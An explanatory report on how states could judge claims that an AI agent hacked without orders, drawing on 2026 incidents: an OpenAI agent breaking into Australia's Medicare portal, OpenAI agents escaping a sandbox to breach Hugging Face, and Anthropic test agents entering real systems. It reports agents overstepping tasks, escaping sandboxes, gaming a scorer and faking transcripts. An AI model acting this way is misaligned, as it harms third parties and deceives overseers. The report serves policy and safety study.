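# When a state says an AI agent acted without orders: checking the claim and answering it

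## What the claim says and why a rival would doubt it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal set by a person or an organization, working on computers by itself over many steps. Companies use agents to write software or schedule meetings. Armed forces want them for hacking. US Army Cyber Command is developing a platform, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that would send agents into an adversary's computer systems to "neutralize" targets, as Biddle reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026). Agents also get into systems where nobody sent them. In October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that AI models under test had broken into Indian organizations' live systems and read confidential records, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). The companies that supplied the models had told CERT-In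 that their agents went beyond their assigned tasks.

A government could one day say that its AI agent acted without orders. Suppose one state's cyber agency runs such an agent, and one night the system that schedules cranes at a rival's largest port stops working, leaving ships queued outside the harbor. A few hours later, an official from the first state calls to say that the agent was theirs but nobody told it to do this. The official says they have stopped the agent and it will not happen again.

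That is the no-orders claim. The state making it is the claimant, and the state with the port, which must decide whether to believe it, is the affected state.

### Four statements in one phone call

The official has made four statements, and any one of them could be true while another is false.

The easiest part of the claim to check is whether the agent belonged to the claimant. If the claimant can give the minute the agent got in and the commands it ran, and these match the port engineers' own logs, then the claimant either ran the agent or watched it very closely.

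The claim that nobody ordered the act is much harder to prove to the affected state, because it is a negative. The obvious evidence is the transcript, the stored record of the agent's instructions, written reasoning, commands and results, but it covers only what reached the machine. If an officer gave the agent the port's passwords and a vague goal, hoping for the result that followed, the transcript would contain no order to stop the cranes. An investigator would also want the agent's settings and the paperwork of the unit that ran it. Even if nobody ordered the disruption, someone may have ordered the agent into the port's network to spy. In that case, an official might have to admit to the espionage to give an honest account of the disruption.

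An old transcript hardly helps to show that the agent has stopped, because that claim is about the present. The relevant evidence is closed accounts, changed passwords and a search for anything the agent left running. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes agents that could start additional copies of themselves, so shutting down one process may not show that the agent has stopped. The agent's own account is not reliable evidence either. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the condition of the computer contradicted the report. The affected state can at least search its own network itself.

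No record can prove the claim that it will not happen again, because the claim concerns the future. The claimant would have to find the cause, remove it, and show the affected state enough of the change for that state to rely on it. Lawyers call a promise of this kind, backed by stated measures, an assurance of non-repetition. An official who telephones within hours cannot yet have diagnosed the cause, and so has no basis for such an assurance.

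### How an agent comes to act outside its orders

Nobody writes out an agent's moves in advance, but an experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows what people do decide. In early 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of agents that ran on OpenClaw, a free software framework. Two parties had shaped each agent beforehand. The model's provider had trained it and built in general constraints. The operator, whom the researchers call the "owner", had written instruction files, chosen the agent's tools and set its permissions. The software puts the instruction files in front of the model at every turn. The model then works out the steps toward goals that arrive as ordinary sentences in a chat or an email, or from a timer that by default wakes the agent every thirty minutes to look for anything that needs attention.

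An operator therefore approves a goal and a set of powers, and the agent may use those powers in a way the operator did not foresee. One agent in the experiment, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email client altogether when it faced a conflict over keeping something confidential. It did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone. The event behind the phone call is roughly the same, with a port's scheduling server in place of the email client.

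The researchers had also given their agents unrestricted access to the command line and let them edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. An investigator checking a no-orders claim may therefore find an instruction file that differs from the one the operator wrote, and only a history of every edit would show who added which line.

Sometimes the cause lies further back, in the model's training. Misaligned behavior is behavior that a model's developer did not intend and would not approve. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticized earlier warnings about misaligned AI for never specifying how such a system would get from a bad objective to large-scale damage. Much of that is easier to explain for an agent that a military has built to attack networks, because the operator has already given it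 the tools and the access.

Military goals also make it unclear what counts as an "order". According to a document that Biddle obtained, neutralizing a target under ECHOTRIBBLE could include disabling a threat "completely or temporarily" or deleting it from the target. If an agent with that mandate classed a port's software as a threat and deleted it, its operator could truthfully say that nobody had named the port, but few affected states would be satisfied with that answer.

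### Five situations the port cannot tell apart

The simplest possibility is that the claimant ordered the attack and is lying. The transcript may not reveal this. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used its Claude model for espionage with little human input. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security firm Irregular, explains that the group's software had split the work into pieces, so Anthropic saw thousands of small, plausible security tasks rather than one dramatic request to attack.

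The operator may instead have given a loose instruction, such as a request for shipping data, and the agent broke something while carrying it out. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that turned to hacking during ordinary office jobs, although none of their instructions mentioned security or hacking.

In another version of the claim, the operator set a clear limit, either a written rule or a technical barrier, and the agent overrode it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts that OpenAI had tried to confine its models to a closed test environment before they broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. An operator in this position has the best case for sympathy, though it still chose to run an agent it could not control.

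An accident can also happen when a test is wrongly connected to the internet. Suppose the cyber agency builds a mock port for practice, tells its agent to shut the port down, and fails to notice that the practice network has a route to the outside. The agent follows its instructions and hits a real port. The transcript would contain an explicit order to attack a port, even though the claimant did not intend this attack. The transcript of an accident can therefore look worse than the transcript of a real operation whose planners divided it into harmless-looking tasks.

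Finally, a third party may have hijacked the agent. Shapira and colleagues saw agents obey people who had no authority over them, and found that an outsider could pose as the owner. A third country that wanted trouble between two rivals could exploit this. In that case, someone other than the operator ordered the act, and the claimant may not know it when it makes the claim.

All five could look the same to the port's engineers, who would see connections, scans, stolen passwords and a dead server. They might not notice even that much. Irregular notes that the commands in the espionage campaign resembled what a busy internal engineer might run on any day. The five differ almost entirely in what people on the claimant's side told the agent and what they had set it up to do.

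### Reasons to doubt the call

A state that had ordered the attack would have strong reason to make the same claim. Under Bayes' rule, the affected state updates its odds that the rival ordered the attack by multiplying them by the chance that a guilty state would make the claim and dividing by the chance that an innocent one would. If both would always make it, the affected state learns nothing from the claim. Suppose instead that the affected state starts at four to one on guilt, and thinks that an innocent state would always make the claim while a guilty one would make it half the time and otherwise deny everything. The claim then lowers the odds to two to one, so the affected state still thinks it more likely than not that the rival ordered the attack.

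The timing of the call can change these numbers. The Straits Times reported that none of the Indian organizations had noticed the intrusions and that the AI companies raised the alarm in every case. A guilty state has little reason to disclose a successful attack that nobody has noticed, so a call that comes before the affected state has traced the attack deserves more belief than one that comes after. An early call is not conclusive, since a guilty state that expects to be discovered within days might also call early.

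A state affected by a rival's AI agent is unlikely to start by assuming an accident, because states already appear to use agents on purpose. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), US officials believe that hackers tied to China most likely carried out recent breaches of systems used by the CIA and the FBI, and that the hackers used Artex, a tool that automates attacks with AI agents.

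A rival may also doubt the claim because the state making it holds the evidence needed to check it. India's agency depended on the companies even to learn of the break-ins. The operator of a port whose cranes have stopped knows more than that, but the claimant has the instructions, settings and transcript, and could edit them before showing them. It may also refuse to show them, sincerely or as a pretext, because the transcript of a state's hacking agent would reveal which weaknesses it exploits. Just Security recommends that, if private firms run AI operations for the US government, the government require tamper-proof logs, a means of shutting agents down and reports whenever an operation exceeds its set scope. Those reports would go to congressional committees, and the public would see as much of them as possible. A foreign government could count on seeing only the public part, although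 the logs would at least exist if Washington decided to open them.

The affected state also has little time. CERT-In found that criminals with AI tools had cut attacks that once took days to a few hours, and that victims who did not fully clean up their systems were attacked again within days. A port authority facing a state's agent would have to assume a similar pace. Its government may need to decide whether to cut connections or retaliate before anyone has read any of the transcript, and it could end up punishing an accident or excusing a deliberate attack.

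### Denying the intent instead of the source

Governments accused of hacking usually challenge the evidence or stay silent, rather than claim that an AI agent acted without orders. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains that it linked to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that the US statement "lacks factual evidence", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). After Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of smearing China, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. When British officials forecast in November 2026 that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028, the foreign ministry's spokesperson objected to the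 lack of evidence, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). Lin also complained that the United States had never responded to Chinese accusations about an intrusion into China's National Time Service Center.

In all of these replies, the accused state disputes or avoids the question of where an attack came from. The dispute is then over attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and who ordered it. An affected state can do much of that work alone, from its own logs and intelligence. A state that says its AI agent acted without orders admits that the agent carried out the operation and disputes only who ordered it, which is the harder part for the affected state to investigate.

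A no-orders claim could also help a liar in a way that an ordinary denial could not. Plausible deniability means arranging an act so that its sponsor can credibly deny having ordered it, and in cyberspace it has mostly depended on weak attribution. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail, since an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. A believable no-orders claim would weaken deterrence even where attribution works perfectly, because an aggressor that was caught could blame its software. But the claimant admits to having run the agent, and may have to apologize, pay compensation or accept inspections as a result, so a state that could still get away with denying it was the source would normally prefer to do that.

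### No public case between rivals so far

As of December 6, 2026, no public report has surfaced, at least in English, of a state telling a rival that its AI agent acted without orders, though a government could have said so in private. The claim has not been made publicly about the latest AI intrusion between rivals, the Artex breaches. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about the breaches, and that Beijing denies accusations of this kind.

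One episode came close to this situation from the rival's side. In September 2026 China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website during tests and used it to trade answers and tricks for evading restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported that the ministry wrote of a breach in AI's "safety boundaries". A rival government can evidently discuss an American company's agents as a safety problem, at least when the damage is small and the website is in a third country.

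Evidence on the no-orders claim therefore has to come from several kinds of case, some directly relevant and some only analogous. The company break-ins of 2026 are direct evidence that agents do act without orders. Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026) describes one of them, an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian national healthcare database. The break-ins are only an analogy for how one state would treat another's explanation, because the claimant was a company and Australia and India had no reason to see it as an enemy. Accidental strikes that one state has explained to a rival involve the right relationship, but the weapon was not an AI agent. Denials about proxies, groups outside the government that act in a state's interest, are also analogies, because proxies are people, who can take a hint and keep a secret. Methods for proving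 what an operator told an agent apply directly to the transcript, whoever the claimant is, and the law of state responsibility applies directly to governments. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 is direct evidence of what two rivals were willing to set up, but it falls far short of showing that either would believe the other.

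## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It also ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the website's server. OpenAI later told the Australian government about the break-in and said it was unintentional.

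This appears to be the best-documented case of an operator telling a government that an agent had acted without orders. On November 23, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged the main ones into a timeline.

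### What the agent did, and on what date

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run its own instructions on the server by sending them through the public reporting page, which required no account or password. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

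The Medicare case most closely resembles one of the possible explanations for the stopped cranes at the port: an operator gives an agent an ordinary task, and the agent hacks to finish it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent kept running into blocks on the information it was trying to get and found a way around them, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

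Reports give different dates for the access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated it to June 18. Information Age's timeline, drawn from the tabled documents, puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on Friday, June 19. Both dates are correct, because it was then still June 18 in Coordinated Universal Time (evening) and in California (late morning). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), reports that Albanese gave the date as July 18. That is almost certainly a slip for June, since SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying "June" and OpenAI's account gives June too. Anyone matching a claimant's transcript against an affected state's logs would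 first have to establish which time zone each uses.

### The email to a tip-off inbox

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, it searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by August 12 its security team had recorded the portal incident internally. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion (counting from June 18) and about four weeks after the internal record.

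Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from a website that tracks AI incidents, gives OpenAI's explanation for those four weeks. The company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Any claimant would face this choice, because the other side stays exposed while the claimant waits for a diagnosis. For at least four weeks, OpenAI had a record of a working way into a government server, and the server's owner did not know about it.

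OpenAI sent the five-paragraph email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

In the email, OpenAI's security team explained how the model had gotten in and identified the web page and a data file involved. The model had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, or that it had deleted data or set up a way to return. The company offered to brief the agency's security staff and to provide "supporting evidence".

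The description of what the model did was the most useful part for an investigator, because it gave Services Australia specific things to look for on its own server, such as the test file. The institute that the agent had failed to get into could also search its logs for the attempt. The reassurances were harder to check, because a finding of "no evidence" of further harm depends on how thorough the search was, and OpenAI was still searching. Bot Mutiny reported in early October that the agent had reached four government systems in June. A week later, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentioned that OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site. An affected state that had treated the first account as complete would have underestimated the extent of the problem.

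OpenAI worded its no-orders claim in several ways. In September a spokesperson said that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia for an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a post dated September 28, says that the models accessed websites "in ways they were not authorised to". On October 6 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that they had done so "in ways they were not directed to". Only Kwon clearly denied that the models were following an instruction. A company's instructions can make a result likely even if the company does not intend it, for example if it rewards a model for finding an answer without penalizing it for how it does so. The post also leaves unclear whether the models lacked authorization from OpenAI or from the websites' owners.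 Australia had little reason to press these differences, but a rival's lawyers would.

### Two weeks in Canberra

Nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours. The cybersecurity team found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday the team began testing whether the flaw was real, and its head, Garrett McDonald, told other technology executives at the agency about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked on it overnight. On Tuesday, September 15, the team confirmed the flaw, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic spying and cyber defense for the government.

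The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute all heard the news nine days after the email arrived. An AI agent breaking into a government system would seem to fall within the responsibilities of the Coordinator and the Institute. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after OpenAI had offered to provide them, according to the Guardian's timeline, which Bot Mutiny relayed.

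The staff seem to have handled the message as a tip about a flaw, which is what that inbox was for. If so, they did their job reasonably well, confirming the flaw within two working days of opening the email. Nobody had given them a procedure for recognising that the message was also a foreign company's admission of a break-in. OpenAI could have reached someone more senior. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, but Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

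Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22. Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing. The next day Albanese and Altman spoke by telephone while both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese then told reporters about the break-in, when it was already the morning of September 24 in Australia. According to the tabled messages, government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready. As the claimant, OpenAI could choose when to tell the public, which gave it some power over a government that was still checking its story.

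### What Australia could check without OpenAI

Services Australia could confirm the flaw on its own, and could also close the portal and move the data to more secure systems, as it did. The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, a search of the affected computers for traces of what an intruder did. On September 23 Prime Minister Albanese said that the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of Services Australia's network. He also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, but did not make clear whether the investigators had found those files or OpenAI had described them.

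Australia had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why the country's security agencies had missed it. The government therefore depended on OpenAI both to learn of the break-in and to explain it. Once it had the email, it could check the technical parts, but otherwise it would have had no particular reason to search that server.

The Australian government had no access to the agent's instructions. Albanese told reporters he assumed the agent had been studying drug spending for commercial reasons. OpenAI said the agent had been taking part in an internal evaluation. Both could be true, because a company may test a model on questions that its customers would pay to have answered. But the prime minister was still guessing why the agent had sought the data, even though officials had received a technical briefing and he had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive.

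Ministers nevertheless repeated the no-orders claim as fact. Marles compared the data to something behind a fence and said the agent had climbed over: "It wasn't asked to." A day after Albanese's announcement, or the same day in Australia, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a review, which describes the episode as a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". In the remarks the Associated Press reported, Gallagher did not say whether OpenAI had shown officials the transcript or only described it.

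The government still had decent grounds for believing OpenAI. The company had no obvious reason to break into a health statistics server deliberately when it could have read much of the data on the public page. OpenAI also came forward before anyone in Australia had noticed the intrusion, which counts in its favor, as an early call would in the port example. But these arguments about motive do not show what the agent's instructions were. They would also be much weaker if the operator were an intelligence service, because intelligence services routinely break into other countries' systems.

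Australia also had to trust what other companies told it. At the October 6 hearing, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, said it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems. No one else had the transcripts or had reviewed them.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misaligned behavior

OpenAI was under pressure over disclosure before Australia went public. Earlier in September, Reuters had reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website. China's Ministry of State Security later used the episode as a warning. OpenAI discussed the incident only after the Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said at the time that the industry had no clear standard yet for reporting misaligned behavior that appears during training, testing or use.

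On September 16, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behavior, including which examples it will report and what each report will include. According to the Associated Press, the framework covers models that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. OpenAI also released six reports that day on behavior it had seen in the previous six months.

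The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted this would be enough. The Medicare case gives them some support. OpenAI's security team had looked for the incident, found it and recorded it by August 12. The failure came afterward, when the company had to decide whom to tell and how soon. The framework does not remove the problem because it leaves those decisions to the company, although a published commitment makes a long silence harder to defend.

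Regular reporting could also make a later no-orders claim about a serious incident more believable, if the operator has a record of admitting small accidents that nobody else had noticed. The operator would have to report embarrassing cases too, and outsiders cannot easily see what it has left out.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI was releasing a new model, Astra, whose written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did. An operator of such a model could show an affected state the full transcript and still leave it unsure why the agent acted. But the transcript would still contain the instructions and commands, which matter more for determining who ordered the act.

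### What Australia asked for and what it did

Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that doing so by an email to a general address was unacceptable. Neither complaint was about whether the company was telling the truth.

OpenAI apologized on September 29, Australian time, and promised money for cyber defenses and for a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon apologized again at the hearing a week later and said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. His statement comes close to an assurance of non-repetition, but its value depends on whether Australia can check the measures. The government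 has since considered placing obligations on AI companies, including a requirement to let independent evaluators test their models.

The government also set up a taskforce and ordered departments to urgently examine the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review, with help from the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia itself. The terms of reference required the reviewers to examine reporting rules, how agencies pass warnings to one another, what AI companies owe the government during an incident, and whether existing offenses and penalties deter such incidents. The terms did not list testing OpenAI's account of why its agent broke in.

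Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations on November 10 and accepted all of them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the government did not release the report or its findings. The public therefore cannot see whether officials independently confirmed the claim that the agent acted without orders.

One recommendation is that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents, including misaligned behavior and break-ins by agents, within a fixed time. Another is that it explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents, including near misses, modeled on an existing Australian scheme that limits how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyber incident. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the proposals set no reporting rule or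 start date. Albanese has said a new AI safety regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

Of the review's recommendations, the one on criminal law bears most directly on the no-orders claim. In September Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. By November the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties. The review recommended that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply where a company's AI model does harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it.

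Under such a law a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone had ordered the act. The argument would be about precautions, such as whether it was reasonable to give a model without the usual safeguards open access to the internet. Precautions are much easier to investigate than what somebody wanted an agent to do. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke defended the approach by saying there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

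Such an offense could also discourage companies from reporting, which matters here because Australia learned of the break-in only from OpenAI. A company that expects to be prosecuted may keep quiet about an intrusion nobody else has found. The protections for companies that report promptly are presumably meant to offset this, but the government has yet to say how the two proposals would work together.

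### If the email had come from a rival

Australia and the United States are close allies, and Albanese could settle the immediate question by phoning OpenAI's chief executive. A parliamentary committee could then question one of the company's senior officers in public. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since Australia's land and renewable energy make it attractive for AI data centers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A rival state's cyber agency would not send an officer to testify, and an affected state would have few comparable ways to make it cooperate.

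The operator was also a company with no obvious use for the break-in. Whether international law would treat a company's agent as acting for its home state is a separate question, but Australia does not appear to have seriously considered that someone had sent the agent to spy. The same admission could satisfy an ally and leave a rival suspicious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Australia had put the odds of a deliberate break-in at one to fifty, and thought a guilty operator would be a tenth as likely as an innocent one to report an intrusion nobody had noticed. The email would have lowered the odds to one to five hundred. A state that starts at four to one on a rival's guilt, as in the port example, and applies the same factor of ten ends up at two to five. That is still a 29 percent chance that the rival ordered the attack, which is too high for most governments to drop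 the matter.

The low sensitivity of the data made the incident easier to handle. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described the portal as containing private information, but the government said the data was not sensitive. Marles said the information the agent had accessed had since become public. Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but warned that a similar one elsewhere could be more serious. OpenAI could disclose the flaw its agent had found without giving up much, which a military hacking unit often could not do. To check a rival's account, the affected state might also have to reveal how its own network worked.

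At least some of the government's delays would probably recur if the warning came from a rival's military. Services Australia was slowed by a weekend, a tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and the lack of a clear route to senior officials, none of which depended on who had sent the email. A military's message would presumably have reached senior officials faster once somebody had read it. Even so, the Australian team took from Friday afternoon until Tuesday to confirm a single flaw that the other side had already explained, on a server where nothing had stopped working.

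## Test agents that broke into real systems in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, led OpenAI to review its old records, where it found the Medicare intrusion. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute reported break-ins by agents they had been testing. Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents.

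Unlike the agent in Australia, which was supposed to be doing research, these agents had orders to hack. In a typical test, the operator hides a piece of text called the flag on a practice computer, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Operators often turn off the filters that stop the public version of a model from hacking, so that they can measure the most the model can do. A state's cyber agency would likewise have to explain how an agent ordered to attack one target came to attack another.

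### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. But the agents could download software packages through an internal OpenAI service that could reach the internet.

The exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in the package service, and from July 8 they exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' login credentials, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

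Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from end to end. Its staff had worked this out from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they did not know which model the agents ran on. They had first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the work because the material looked like an attack, so they switched to a model they could run on their own computers. An affected state could run into the same obstacle, and might not want to send its evidence to an AI company in the claimant's country anyway.

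OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert went off inside OpenAI, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

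This is strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because two organizations investigated separately and their details matched. But OpenAI was late to admit it. The Decoder reported that by then at least a week had passed since the first problematic behavior, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

### What Hugging Face's logs could not show

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its computers, but not their instructions, the sandbox they had escaped, or the alarms they had set off at OpenAI.

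On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the notes the agents were exchanging. That may well be right, but a rival who heard the same story would ask whether somebody had decided to let the agents carry on, and the answer could only come from the operator's internal messages.

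The two companies' accounts also changed as they learned more. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later replaced its stronger wording about the answers with a statement about apparent connections. By then its account was no longer fully independent because, according to Fortune, OpenAI had contributed to its longer report. The short announcement of July 16 is more independent evidence, since Hugging Face wrote it before anyone there knew that OpenAI was involved.

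Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached a different view of the motive after OpenAI let them read the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They already had a way of producing the flags, but they were afraid that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, which it apparently did not do.

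Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it fell outside their assigned tasks. This is the best evidence that the agents exceeded their instructions. It is also consistent with the test's design. The test was meant to measure whether an agent could exploit the flaw itself, and the sandbox was supposed to keep agents off the internet.

OpenAI had also shaped the agents through training. The model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. When OpenAI reviewed that training, it found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for breaking out of the bounds of a task, and that this behavior had become more common during one training run. Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar conduct. An affected state that asked only for the agent's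 instructions would not learn this.

### Transcripts that the agents had tampered with

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged limits to their investigation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators said the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also admitted weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again.

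A more basic problem is that agents had faked some of the output in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The agents thought the scorer would read the record of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify it. All the fakes the investigators saw were small trials. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt added that they had not seen an agent succeed in changing the original stored transcripts.

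OpenAI, however, reported that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside finding unless the two describe different records or different attempts. An affected state has to consider that the agent, as well as the claimant, may have a motive to alter the transcript. Even an honest operator would have to check the transcript against records that the agent could not reach, such as the victim's logs.

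OpenAI says that on July 25 it stopped all use and training of the main model and the models derived from it. Hugging Face could confirm that the intrusion into its own systems had ended, but had to rely on OpenAI's statements for the rest.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents. All three had happened in test environments built by its partner Irregular, the security firm that had also studied office agents turning to hacking. A fourth incident, from January, became public on September 9 after the first review had missed it.

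In all four cases, the agents' instructions said that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. This was untrue because someone had misconfigured the environment and left a connection open. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the public accounts, attributed the error partly to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The incidents therefore resemble the earlier example of the mock port.

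The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and it chose to do so by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new uploads. The agent then used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's live database.

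Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed to find the flag on its practice target, a fictional company, and searched elsewhere. It found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account. This happened in four runs, though the one Anthropic studied most closely was the most aggressive. When the test environment shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, the model broke into neighboring computers instead.

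The January case reflects worst on the people who set up the test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit because it could not finish, but the quit command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

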